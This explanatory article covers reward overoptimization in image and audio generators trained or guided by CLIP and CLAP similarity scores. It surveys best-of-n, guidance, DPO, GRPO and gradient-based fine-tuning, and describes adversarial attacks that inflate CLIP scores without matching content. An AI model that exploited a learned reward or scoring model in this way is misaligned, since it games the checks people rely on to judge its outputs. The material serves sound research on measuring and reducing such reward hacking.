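# Overoptimization of embedding-similarity rewards in image and audio generators

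## What a similarity score measures and how optimizing it goes wrong

To measure how well a generated image or audio clip fits its text prompt, developers often use CLIP, a pair of neural networks for images and text that OpenAI released in 2021, or CLAP, its counterpart for audio. Both turn the prompt and the output into vectors (lists of numbers) and compare them to produce a single similarity score. Many developers also use this score as a reward, and guide, select or train a generator to raise it. This improves the fit at first, but past some point the score can keep rising while the fit stays the same or gets worse. Researchers call this overoptimization, or reward hacking.

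### How CLIP and CLAP learn to match

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet and trained CLIP's two networks on them together. One network turns an image into a vector and the other does the same for a text. Each training step uses a batch of N matching pairs and compares every image with every text. Training pulls the vectors of the N matching pairs together and pushes apart those of the N² − N mismatched combinations. At the team's batch size of 32,768, each step has more than a billion mismatched combinations.

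The loss, which is the quantity that training lowers, works like a multiple-choice test. Write s_ij for the similarity of image i and text j. For each image, a softmax function turns the N similarities into probabilities, and the real text gets

p_i = exp(s_ii / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij / τ).

The loss for that image is −log p_i, which is small when the real text gets nearly all the probability. The loss for each text is calculated the same way over the images, and the total loss is the average of the two directions. The temperature τ controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect the probabilities. It started at 0.07 and was adjusted during training.

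The loss depends only on differences between similarities, so adding 0.1 to every similarity in the batch leaves it unchanged. Training therefore teaches the networks to rank, and a score of 0.35 has no fixed meaning such as "complete match". A generator whose output already satisfies the prompt can usually still raise its score.

*CLAP* (Elizalde, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2022) trained a model with the same kind of loss on 128,010 pairs of audio and text, taking five seconds of each clip. The captions mostly describe sound events, scenes, actions and objects, so the model recognizes these much better than spoken words. Without further training, it sorted recordings from a benchmark of 50 sound classes with 82.6 percent accuracy. On spoken keywords it reached 10.6 percent, where guessing gives 8.3, so its score is a very poor measure of whether a clip contains the right spoken words. Other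 groups have since trained their own CLAP models, and OpenAI trained eight CLIP models of different designs and sizes, so a score can only be compared with others from the same version.

In both models the similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For a prompt vector t and an output vector v,

score = (t · v) / (‖t‖ ‖v‖).

In a two-dimensional example, a prompt has the vector (0.8, 0.6) and two outputs have the vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0). All three vectors have length 1, so the denominator is 1. The first output scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, and the second scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.80. Any output that the network maps to the same direction as the prompt gets the maximum score of 1, regardless of what it looks or sounds like.

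In practice, the vectors have hundreds of dimensions. The cosine can range from −1 to 1, although the CLAP score in *Human-CLAP* (2025) sets negative values to zero. Scores for good matches are usually far below 1, partly because image vectors and text vectors lie in separate regions of the space. *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) shows examples in which both good and bad images have CLIP scores between 0.32 and 0.38.

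### What the training leaves out

The training pairs are ordinary pictures and recordings with ordinary captions. None were made to raise a CLIP or CLAP score, so the networks were not trained to give low scores to outputs made for that purpose.

The wrong texts in a batch are also easy to rule out, since most of them describe something else. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (2022) reports that a model can match images and texts well in existing datasets without using word order or composition, and suggests that this may be why CLIP-like models never had to learn them. CLIP thus treats a caption much like a bag of words, with a score that depends on whether the named things are present and hardly at all on how they relate. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) tested CLIP on pairs of captions,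 one correct and one with the attributes swapped ("orange square and blue triangle" against "blue square and orange triangle"). CLIP picked the correct caption in 50 to 56 percent of cases, depending on the dataset.

It is less clear how deep the weakness goes. Koishigarina and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the image vectors alone, and on one dataset it named the color of a given object with 96 percent accuracy. The image vectors therefore contain the information, but it is lost when the cosine compares image with text. Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, argue that the geometry causes the problem. They prove, for a simplified world of objects and attributes, that no space with one vector per image and cosine similarity can represent basic content correctly and also handle which attribute belongs to which object, or spatial relations, or negation. The proof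 is compatible with the classifier's success because it applies to an ideal encoder, which real CLIP vectors only approximate. Either way, a reward based on the plain cosine barely reflects arrangement.

### The curve of overoptimization

A developer can optimize several kinds of generator. Diffusion models start from random noise and remove it step by step, conditioned on the prompt. Flow models learn a velocity field that carries noise to a finished image or clip. A GAN (generative adversarial network) turns a short vector of numbers into an image in one pass, and it learns by competing with a second network trained to distinguish its images from real ones. Other generators are programs that draw with curves or set a synthesizer's controls, and these have not been trained on real pictures or recordings.

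Raising the score often makes an image match its prompt better. In *VQGAN-CLIP*, Crowson, Biderman and colleagues (2022) started with random values for a GAN-type generator's latent code and adjusted them over 400 steps to move the image's vector toward the prompt's. People rated how well images matched their prompts on a scale from 1 to 5. The *VQGAN-CLIP* images averaged 4.6, against 3.3 for the best of the three competing systems, even though the competitors' images were the best of five tries.

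With more optimization, the similarity score keeps rising. Human ratings rise with it at first, then flatten, then fall. Overoptimization begins where the ratings and the score diverge.

The term "overoptimization" comes from work on language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, who would have cost too much, and called its output the gold score. They trained smaller reward models on comparisons labelled by this model, then optimized a language model against the smaller ones. They used both reinforcement learning and best-of-n, which means drawing n outputs and keeping the one with the highest score. As optimization continued, the smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

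They measured the amount of optimization as a distance d from the original model, the square root of the KL divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another). For best-of-n the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at d = α/2β, and at d = α/β the whole gain is gone. For reinforcement learning the fit was R(d) = d(α − β log d), which also rises and falls. Larger reward models had smaller values of β, so they withstood more optimization. The best-of-n formula held up in a real test as well: the team settled on it with data up to n = 1,000 and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. That is less of a leap than it sounds. The divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so sixty times as many draws increase d by only about 30 percent.

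In a follow-up, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found that the useful amount of optimization, measured as divergence, grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. Ten times as many comparisons allow only about 2.3 more units of divergence.

These formulas give no numbers for CLIP or CLAP, which were trained on captions rather than on preferences between outputs, but the same shape of curve does appear in image generation. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on CLIP and on three other rewards, and they use example images to show that excessive optimization worsened both prompt match and image quality. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) reports measurements, though for a different reward. Early in training, that reward rose together with PickScore, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on human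 preferences and not used in the training. Later, PickScore stalled or even declined. In audio, *Investigating Group Relative Policy Optimization for Diffusion Transformer based Text-to-Audio Generation* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on the CLAP score alone raised that score but worsened the Fréchet distance, which compares generated clips with real ones.

### Noisy, blind and exploited scores

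A score can be wrong in several ways, and people often run them together. The simplest is noise. Suppose the score equals the true quality plus an independent random error, and both follow a normal distribution. Whoever selects for a high score then selects partly for lucky errors. Gao and colleagues show that the expected true gain is the gain in the score multiplied by

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

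If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is real. The real fraction is never negative, so under these assumptions more selection always improves quality, even with noise of this kind.

CLIP makes many mistakes even on images that nobody has optimized. Kim and colleagues had three people judge each of 27,500 Stable Diffusion images as a good or bad match, then checked how often CLIP scored a good image above a bad one for the same prompt. It did so about 72 percent of the time for prompts that name two objects and 60 percent for prompts that specify a number of objects, where guessing would give 50 percent. In one example, for the prompt "a book and a teddy bear", a bad image scored 0.352 and a good one scored 0.324. Some of this error is surely noise, but the poor result on counting seems to come more from the score hardly changing when the number of objects does.

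Optimizing a score that ignores some aspect of an image puts no pressure on that aspect in either direction, so errors in it can go uncorrected. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) assembled 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one with visible defects such as distorted objects. The reward HPS, a CLIP model fine-tuned on human preferences, favored the clean image in 108 pairs, close to chance. A reward that relies on an object detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs. The team then trained a generator on these rewards, separately and combined, and on a third that checks whether the image matches the prompt. Defects appeared whichever reward they used, including warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

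Unlike a blind spot, an exploitable feature raises the score, so optimization pushes the generator toward the fault. In the same experiments, HPS gave higher scores to vivid color, and the generator trained on it produced oversaturated, unrealistic pictures. Vivid color may well correlate with people's preferences in ordinary images, but an optimizer pushes it far past the range where that holds. Gao and colleagues describe the same mechanism with answer length, and they attribute most of the fall in their gold score to this mechanism and to features that the reward ignores. Hong and colleagues call both the distorted objects and the colors "reward hacking", but the distinction matters in practice. One can find a blind spot by altering ordinary images and checking whether the score changes, whereas an exploitable feature may become apparent only after someone has optimized against the score.

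### Textures, copied words and stacked sounds

Similarity rewards for images and audio fail in three recurring ways. In the first, the optimizer fills the picture with textures that move its vector toward the prompt's without forming the objects the prompt names. Crowson and colleagues saw a mild form of this. They averaged the score over many altered copies of each image, but patches of unwanted texture often remained, so they added a penalty to suppress them.

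The second failure involves written text. CLIP has some ability to recognize text, as Radford and colleagues note, so a picture that shows the words of the prompt may score well without showing what they describe. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports "gigantic text overlays" from image generators, but those generators were rewarded for rendering text, not for similarity.

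The third concerns audio. In *Do Audio Representations Compose Additively?*, Xue, Guo and colleagues (2026) estimated what each type of sound contributes to the CLAP vector, then added these contributions to predict the average vector of an unseen combination. The predictions had an average cosine of 0.69 with the true vectors, against 0.27 when the researchers shuffled the labels. In a second test, a cruder method that borrowed the vectors of combinations with overlapping labels scored 0.61, against 0.67 for addition, so addition explains only part of the accuracy. Their analysis ignores the order of the sounds and involves no optimization. But if CLAP's vector for a scene is roughly the sum of its sounds, a generator can raise its score by playing every sound in the prompt at once, even where the prompt asks for one after another.

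## Choosing how to apply the score

How severe these faults become depends partly on how the developer applies the score. The gentlest method is to generate several outputs and keep the one with the highest score. The most forceful is to calculate how each of the generator's weights affects the score and change the weights to raise it.

Some methods need only the value of the score, while others need its gradient, which lists how much the score would change if each pixel or weight were increased slightly on its own.

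| Method | What it changes | What it needs from the score |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Which finished output the user gets | Value |
| Guidance | Each step of sampling | Gradient |
| Direct optimization | The pixels, latent code or synthesizer settings of one output | Gradient, or value with a slower search |
| Preference optimization | The generator's weights | Order within each pair |
| Reinforcement learning | The generator's weights | Value |
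| Backpropagation into the weights | The generator's weights | Gradient |

The table orders the methods roughly from weak to strong optimization pressure, but every method has a setting that increases the pressure. For example, a thousand optimization steps on the pixels of one image can raise its score far more than a short round of preference optimization.

### Best-of-n

Best-of-n selects among the original model's outputs without changing its weights, so the user only gets outputs the model could already have produced. Selection changes how often each output appears, but it can make an output at most n times as likely.

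To see the limit, rank everything the model could produce for the prompt by score, and let u be the share of outputs that score lower than a given one. For a single draw, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n draws has a u below some value τ only if all n draws do, which has probability τⁿ. Its density is therefore n uⁿ⁻¹, against 1 for a single draw, and the KL divergence between the two is

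∫₀¹ n uⁿ⁻¹ log(n uⁿ⁻¹) du = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula gives 1.84 nats for n = 16 and 4.55 nats for n = 256 (a nat is the unit of divergence when the logarithm is natural). Gao and colleagues used it as the exact divergence, but *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that it is only an upper bound. In that paper's example of a model with two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, however large n becomes. The formula is nearly exact when the same output hardly ever appears twice, as is normal for images and audio.

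The density n uⁿ⁻¹ is also never larger than n, so if the original model produces a certain picture once in a million draws, best-of-256 returns it at most 256 times in a million.

Even so, selection can pick bad outliers. The divergence is an average over the whole distribution and does not depend on the quality of the top-ranked outputs. Suppose that 1 percent of a generator's outputs contain an exploitable feature that lifts their scores above all the others. With n = 16, the probability of drawing at least one of these outputs, and therefore selecting one, is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or 15 percent. With n = 256, it is 92 percent. If the generator never produces such outputs, drawing more samples does not cause this problem.

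One comparison suggests that selecting images by CLIP score improves their match to the caption but does little for their realism, which the score does not directly measure. Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021) had people compare images from their diffusion model, GLIDE, with images from DALL-E, an earlier OpenAI generator. On caption match, GLIDE won 83 percent of comparisons with unselected DALL-E images, but only 71 percent when CLIP had first selected the best of DALL-E's images. On realism, GLIDE's share barely changed, from 91 to 89 percent. At a lower sampling temperature, which makes DALL-E's output less varied, GLIDE's share fell from 80 to 69 percent on caption match and rose from 84 to 87 percent on realism.

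### Guidance during sampling

At each step of sampling, a diffusion model takes a noisy image x_t and predicts the mean μ and variance Σ of a slightly less noisy one, from which it draws the next image. CLIP guidance shifts the mean in the direction that raises the similarity to the prompt c:

μ̂(x_t | c) = μ(x_t | c) + s · Σ(x_t | c) · ∇(f(x_t) · g(c)).

Here f and g are CLIP's image and text networks, ∇ is the gradient with respect to x_t, and the guidance scale s sets how strongly the gradient affects sampling. The generator's weights do not change, but the sampler can produce images that the original model would almost never generate.

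CLIP was trained on clean images, but most of the images during sampling are full of noise. Earlier programs used the public CLIP models and needed altered copies of each image and extra loss terms to get recognizable results. Nichol and colleagues instead trained a CLIP model on noised images and gave its image encoder the timestep t as an additional input. They found that this simpler method produced images of equal or higher quality.

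Another remedy leaves the scoring model alone and estimates the finished image first. From the network's estimate ε of the noise in x_t, the sampler calculates

x̂₀ = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε) / √ᾱ_t,

where ᾱ_t is the share of the original image's variance that remains at step t, and the scoring model judges x̂₀. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Elucidating the Design Space of Classifier-Guided Diffusion Generation*, tested this with an ordinary image classifier. The Fréchet distance (FID) to real images fell from 8.61 to 7.17, where lower is better. Replacing the classifier's activation functions with smoother ones lowered it further, to 6.61. These figures concern a classifier and not CLIP. The estimate also has a weakness of its own, since early in sampling x̂₀ is a blur unlike the pictures that a scoring model learned from.

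The main alternative, classifier-free guidance, needs no scoring model at all. The diffusion model makes two predictions of the noise, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt ∅, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

ε̂(x_t | c) = ε(x_t | ∅) + s · (ε(x_t | c) − ε(x_t | ∅)).

To make this possible, Nichol and colleagues continued training their 3.5-billion-parameter model with 20 percent of the captions blanked out. The model produced images of 64 × 64 pixels, which a second model enlarged to 256 × 256. They compared the two kinds of guidance on captions from MS-COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs.

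As the team raised the guidance scales, CLIP guidance increased the CLIP score much more than classifier-free guidance did. The team hypothesized that CLIP guidance was finding adversarial examples, images that raise a network's score through a quirk of the network and not through a better match. To check, they asked people to choose the better image from each pair, with 1,000 comparisons on realism and 1,000 on caption match. Each method used the guidance scale that people had preferred in an earlier round.

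| Guidance | Caption match (Elo) | Realism (Elo) |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier-free guidance | 110.9 | 82.7 |
| CLIP guidance | 29.3 | −73.2 |
| None | −106.2 | −88.6 |

In Elo, the rating system used in chess, a lead of d points corresponds to an expected win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)). Classifier-free guidance would beat CLIP guidance in about 71 percent of comparisons on realism and 62 percent on caption match. CLIP guidance would still beat unguided sampling on caption match about 69 percent of the time. However, the CLIP score wrongly ranked CLIP guidance above classifier-free guidance.

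This fits the hypothesis about adversarial examples but does not prove it. People would have chosen the same way if CLIP guidance had made the named objects more prominent but left their arrangement wrong. The inflated score also carried over from one CLIP model to another, since the guidance came from the model trained on noised images and the score came from a separate, public model. This makes the result more worrying for anyone who evaluates with CLIP.

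Classifier-free guidance has since become the basis of recent text-to-image diffusion models (Chae, Choi and colleagues, 2025, *DiffExp*). Developers who add CLIP guidance today are therefore usually adding it to a sampler that already pushes toward the prompt.

### Direct optimization of one output

Direct optimization starts from some output and improves it step by step for a single prompt. If z stands for the numbers that the developer can change and G turns them into an image or clip, each step is

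z ← z + η · ∇_z score(G(z), c),

where η is the step size. When z is the pixels themselves, G does nothing. When z is the latent code of a GAN, as in *VQGAN-CLIP*, G is the GAN's generator. When z is the settings of a synthesizer, G is the synthesizer. If G has no gradient, the developer can try small random changes to z and keep those that raise the score, which takes many more evaluations.

The choice of z determines which faults are possible. If z is the pixels themselves, the result can be any image, including patterns that no camera or painter would produce. If z is a latent code, the result is limited to what the decoder can produce. A synthesizer with forty controls has an even smaller range of outputs, but it hasn't been trained to sound natural, so it can make odd sounds as easily as familiar ones.

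In diffusion models, z can also be the random noise that sampling starts from. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol et al., 2023) describes one such method, DOODL. It needs no training phase, but it is slow to use because it restarts the optimization for every prompt.

Optimizing pixels directly is dangerous because many tiny changes can add up to a large change in the score. A color image of 224 × 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. Suppose that changing any one of them by a single brightness level, out of 256, moves the score by 0.000001. Changing every number by one level in the direction given by the gradient then raises the score by 0.15. The change is hard to see, yet the increase is more than twice the width of the range, 0.32 to 0.38, in which Kim and colleagues found both good and bad images. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel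 out and typically move the score by about 0.0004, which is smaller by a factor of 388, the square root of 150,528. Real networks are not this regular, but the advantage of knowing the gradient still grows with the number of values one can change.

### Preference optimization on ranked pairs

The remaining methods change the generator, so their effects carry over to every later prompt. In preference optimization, the developer generates pairs of outputs for the same prompt and uses the score to label one output in each pair as the winner, x_w, and the other as the loser, x_l.

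Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from an objective that, as Beirami and colleagues point out, many alignment methods share. The objective is to maximize the expected reward r minus β times the KL divergence from the original model. Its exact solution is

p*(x | c) ∝ p_ref(x | c) · exp(r(x, c)/β),

where p_ref is the original model. Solving for r gives β log(p*/p_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. This term cancels when one subtracts the loser's reward from the winner's, so training can work with probabilities alone. It lowers

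L = −log σ(β [log(p_θ(x_w | c)/p_ref(x_w | c)) − log(p_θ(x_l | c)/p_ref(x_l | c))]),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and θ stands for the weights. The loss falls when the winner becomes more likely relative to the loser than it was under the original model. A diffusion model cannot easily calculate the probability of a finished image, so in practice developers substitute a measure of how well it removes noise from that image.

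The loss uses only the order of the two scores. At the start of training, a pair with scores of 0.54 and 0.40 gets the same weight as a pair with 0.42 and 0.40. Extreme scores therefore get no extra weight, but a difference of 0.001, which may be pure noise, counts as a full preference. An output that exploits the score still wins every pair it appears in. If the developer collects all the pairs before training, the generator can learn only from exploits already in those pairs. Online versions keep generating new pairs, which can introduce new exploits.

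### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning treats sampling as a series of decisions. At each step, the generator draws the next image x_(t−1) from a probability distribution that depends on the current image x_t and the prompt. The reward arrives only at the end, when the scoring model judges the finished image x₀. Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, give the basic update, which follows an earlier method called DDPO:

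∇J = E[r(x₀, c) · Σ_t ∇_θ log p_θ(x_(t−1) | x_t, c)].

The update makes every step that led to a high-scoring image more likely. The reward appears only as a multiplier, so it can come from any program that returns a number. DDPO first subtracts each prompt's average reward and divides by the standard deviation of that prompt's rewards, so it has to keep a running record of rewards for every prompt. Zhang and colleagues trained on millions of prompts and used each batch's average reward instead.

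GRPO dispenses with the record by generating a group of G outputs for the same prompt and comparing them with one another. Each output gets an advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group),

and training raises the average, over outputs and steps, of

min(ρ A_i, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i).

Here ρ is the probability of a step under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that generated the group. The clip removes the incentive to move ρ more than ε away from 1 in one round. Many versions also subtract a KL penalty.

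Suppose four images have CLIP scores of 0.40, 0.42, 0.44 and 0.54, and the fourth scores highest because of an exploitable feature. The mean is 0.45 and the standard deviation is 0.054, so the advantages are −0.93, −0.56, −0.19 and +1.67. Training therefore makes only the fourth image more likely. It makes the third less likely, although that is perhaps the best image that doesn't exploit the score. If the fourth image were not in the group, the third image's advantage would be +1.22.

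Clipping offers little protection because it limits the size of each update but not its direction, and training repeats the update over many rounds. Larger groups give an outlier more weight. In a group of G outputs, a single output has a maximum advantage of √(G − 1), which is 1.73 in a group of four and 3.32 in a group of twelve.

Dividing by the standard deviation also means that scores of 0.4400, 0.4402, 0.4404 and 0.4414 produce exactly the same advantages as those in the example. When all the images fit the prompt about equally well, GRPO therefore gives meaningless differences as much weight as large ones.

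Flow models need an adjustment before any of this works, because they turn a given starting noise into an image without further randomness. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, replace the deterministic rule with a random one,

dx = [v + (σ_t²/2t)(x + (1 − t)v)] dt + σ_t dw,

where v is the velocity that the model predicts, dw is random noise and σ_t is its strength. The added term in the brackets compensates for the noise, so that the images at every time t follow the same distribution as before. The team also found that 10 sampling steps were enough during training, although the finished model uses 40.

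Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the generator produces. Chae and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DDPO on the single prompt "a dolphin riding a bike", using ImageReward, a model of human preferences, as the reward. The generator never produced a bicycle during training, so there was no correct image to reinforce. The images changed in style but matched the prompt no better. To get more varied samples, the team weakened classifier-free guidance in the early denoising steps and emphasized random words of the prompt. In their main experiments, which used other reward functions, these changes reached the same reward with about 20 percent fewer samples.

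### Backpropagation of the score into the weights

If the scoring model and the sampler are both differentiable, the developer can skip the trial and error. DRaFT, the method of Clark and colleagues, generates an image from starting noise x_T, scores it and traces the effect of every weight back through the scoring model and all the sampling steps:

θ ← θ + η · ∇_θ r(sample(θ, c, x_T), c).

Tracing the score's effect back through all 50 sampling steps takes a lot of memory. The team saved some by training only a small set of added weights (LoRA) and by recalculating intermediate results instead of storing them. They also tried tracing the effect back through only the last K steps. This was faster, and it worked better because gradients through many steps tended to explode. K = 1 made the most efficient use of computing time. A variant called DRaFT-LV adds fresh noise to the finished image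 several times and combines the resulting gradients to make them less erratic. The older method ReFL stops at a random late step, estimates the finished image from there and scores the estimate.

These methods are fast. DRaFT, for example, was more than 200 times faster than DDPO on a reward that predicts aesthetic ratings from CLIP's features. The images improved at first, then became near-copies of one high-scoring picture. Another experiment rewarded the generator for images of bears, dogs and mice that an image classifier labeled as cats. The animals mostly kept their shapes but gained cat-like textures.

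### Are gradient methods easier to exploit?

Zhang and colleagues hypothesize that methods with access to the reward's gradient are more prone to reward hacking. They trained Stable Diffusion 2 with several methods on 1.5 million prompts, with ImageReward as the reward, and had people compare the results on 400 prompts. ReFL reached the highest reward on prompts like those in training, 1.29 against 0.85 for reinforcement learning and 0.82 for DRaFT. People ranked reinforcement learning first of the five methods, DRaFT third and ReFL fourth. Images from ReFL and DRaFT often had too much detail and fine-grained noise.

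The DRaFT result is more telling because its reward was about the same as that of reinforcement learning, so excessive optimization, as measured by the reward, cannot explain why people liked its images less. But the two methods differed in more than access to the gradient. To prevent overoptimization, the team also trained the reinforcement learning runs on ordinary captioned images with the original diffusion loss. Methods that use only the reward's value took both second and last place in the ranking. ImageReward is not CLIP, so the size of any effect on a plain similarity score remains unknown.

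The hypothesis is plausible because a gradient points directly to small, coordinated pixel changes that random sampling would almost never find. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) supports this indirectly. It reports less reward hacking when the gradients come from a flattened reward model, whose score changes less abruptly with small changes to the image or to the model's own weights. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) instead attributes the problem to applying one reward to all the denoising steps. That practice isn't specific to gradient methods, since GRPO for image generators also commonly assigns the final reward to every step.

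Using only the value is no guarantee of safety. The warped rackets and duplicated limbs that Hong and colleagues found all came from reinforcement learning. With enough training, it can also push the CLIP score just as far. Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *DanceGRPO*, trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the CLIP score alone with four methods:

| Method | Average CLIP score |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.363 |
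| DPO (online version) | 0.367 |
| DDPO | 0.381 |
| ReFL | 0.418 |
| GRPO | 0.421 |

GRPO, which does not use the score's gradient, slightly outperformed ReFL, which does. The comparison comes from the developers of the GRPO version and includes no human ratings of these models, so it shows how strongly each method optimized the score but not how much of the gain was real.

In theory, the choice of method may also matter less than it seems. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) argues that reward hacking follows from the goal of maximizing expected reward, whatever the reward is, whereas Clark and colleagues treat it as a sign of a deficient reward. If only the reward counts, the best strategy for each prompt is to produce the highest-scoring image every time. This explains the loss of variety well, but whether that image is good still depends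 on the reward.

On this evidence, gradient methods probably reach exploits sooner than sampling does, and may reach some that sampling would miss. That does not justify trusting a generator just because its training used only the score's value rather than its gradient. The size of the score's increase over the original model's is a better warning sign than the method used to raise it.

### What developers use now

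In May 2025, Xue, Wu and colleagues wrote that production models relied mainly on DPO and ReFL because earlier reinforcement learning methods became unstable at scale. GRPO has since become a common choice in research. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a generic GRPO training loop for flow models, and *Optimizing Stochastic Policy Geometry for Few-Step Flow Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on the GRPO loss with a KL penalty. In audio, Gu and colleagues have used GRPO to optimize the CLAP score.

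Many of the image systems use rewards other than the plain CLIP score. *Flow-GRPO* used three: rules that check objects, colors and positions, a measure of whether text in the image is correct, and PickScore. The rule-based reward raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score from 63 to 95 percent on GenEval, a benchmark that applies the same kind of checks. Liu and colleagues used a KL penalty to preserve image quality and saw little loss.

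*DanceGRPO* rewards the CLIP score directly, usually together with HPS, a reward that favors attractive pictures. Training the flow model FLUX on HPS alone gave images an unnatural, "oily" look and lowered the CLIP score from 0.405 to 0.376 and the GenEval result from 0.659 to 0.561. Adding the CLIP score as a second reward counteracted these effects, raising the two figures to 0.427 and 0.687 and making the images look more natural.

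Other features of *DanceGRPO* affect how strongly training optimizes the score. It omits the KL penalty by default, because the team saw little difference without it. All the images in a group start from the same noise, since different starting noise led to reward hacking when the team trained video generators. An optional setting draws up to 256 images per prompt and trains only on the eight best and the eight worst. This speeds up training, but as with best-of-n, a larger pool is more likely to contain images that exploit the score, and GRPO then trains the generator to produce more of them.

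## Images with high scores and no recognizable content

An optimizer that raises the CLIP score far enough can produce an image in which people recognize nothing. The clearest cases come from programs that change pixels directly, but milder cases also appear in 3D models and fine-tuned generators.

### How the gradient produces texture

Suppose a program optimizes the pixels of an image directly. If g_i is the gradient for color value i and δ_i is the change to that value, a small step raises the score by about

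Σ_i g_i δ_i.

Each color value adds to this sum separately. A thousand changes scattered over the picture add as much as a thousand that together form an ear, if their gradients are equally large. The many tiny changes that produce a large gain therefore don't need to form an object.

The sum also explains why the result tends to be fine texture. For example, suppose the gradients in a block of 100 pixels all have the same size g, with 60 positive and 40 negative. Brightening the whole block by one level, as one would to draw a pale shape, raises the score by 60g − 40g = 20g. Brightening the 60 and darkening the 40 by one level raises it by 100g, five times as much, and leaves a speckled pattern.

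Ganz and Elad (2023), in *CLIPAG*, calculated CLIP's gradients for photographs and cartoons, with target texts such as "cat" and "Pikachu". The gradients were not visibly related to the texts. They also showed a grid of blocks, because the version of CLIP they used cuts the image into square patches. The gradients of an adversarially trained version did resemble the named things, so the problem comes from what the network learns in ordinary training, not from following gradients in itself.

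Ordinary CLIP's gradient seems to contain some information about large shapes, which the fine detail obscures. In an experiment from *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), the target text was "a beautiful photo of the University of Cambridge, detailed". Optimizing only the full-resolution pixels produced an image that looked like pure noise, and adding random noise during optimization produced only a hint of structure. The pictures became recognizable once the program also optimized low-resolution layers, added them to the full-resolution layer and randomly shifted the image during optimization. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025) reports the same contrast between optimizing pixels directly and optimizing many resolutions together.

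The block of 100 pixels shows why the extra layers help. The gradient for a single coarse pixel covering the whole block is the sum of the gradients for all 100 fine pixels, or 20g. In one step of gradient ascent, the coarse pixel moves 20 times as far as any fine pixel, so broad areas of light and dark change faster than the speckle. Both cases use the same score and differ only in how the program represents the image.

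### Early attacks on the plain score

Researchers encountered this problem the year CLIP was released. In *CLIPDraw*, Frans, Soros and Witkowski (2021) described a program that draws with a few hundred colored curves and adjusts their positions, thickness and colors to raise the CLIP score. They chose curves because strokes have to capture outlines and shapes and are poor at fine texture. To keep the drawings recognizable, the program also scored several distorted copies of each one. They warned that without these copies, such methods often yield "adversarial images that fulfill the numerical objective but are unrecognizable to humans".

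Their side-by-side examples, each made with 250 optimization steps, support this. When the program drew curves without using the distorted copies, the images scored high but looked like nonsense, so restricting it to strokes was not enough by itself. Optimizing raw pixels with the copies gave interesting textures but no coherent arrangement of colors and shapes.

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *FuseDream*, examined the plain score in two case studies. The first attacked a photograph with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every color value by the same small amount ε, up or down according to the sign of its gradient:

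δ_i = ε · sign(g_i).

The altered photograph looked almost identical to the original but had a much higher CLIP score for the target text.

The second case study used BigGAN, a GAN trained on photographs of 1,000 kinds of object. The optimizer started from a latent code that produced a dog and adjusted it to raise the score for "A photo of a cat". The score rose, but the picture remained a dog with slightly different colors. When the team averaged the score over altered copies of the image, the optimizer soon turned the dog into a white cat, which showed that BigGAN could draw one. The plain CLIP score rose by a similar amount in both runs, so it did not show which run had produced a cat.

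### One image that beats ten artworks

An attack on a single text leaves open how far CLIP can go wrong. Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *CLIPMasterPrints*, looked for single images that score highly for many different texts at once. Their search maximizes the score of whichever text currently fits worst,

min_k score(x, c_k),

where x is the image and c_1, c_2 and so on are the texts. The image therefore cannot succeed by matching a few texts very well and neglecting the others.

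The team used three search methods. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changed the pixels directly. Projected gradient descent (PGD) also follows the gradient but keeps the image within a set distance of its starting point. The third, latent variable evolution, uses only the score, not its gradient. An evolutionary algorithm proposes latent codes, the decoder of Stable Diffusion's autoencoder turns each into an image, and CLIP scores the images. The algorithm then proposes new codes closer to those that scored best. For 512 × 512-pixel images, each code has 16,384 numbers. With 33 proposals per round and 18,000 rounds, the search scored about 594,000 images.

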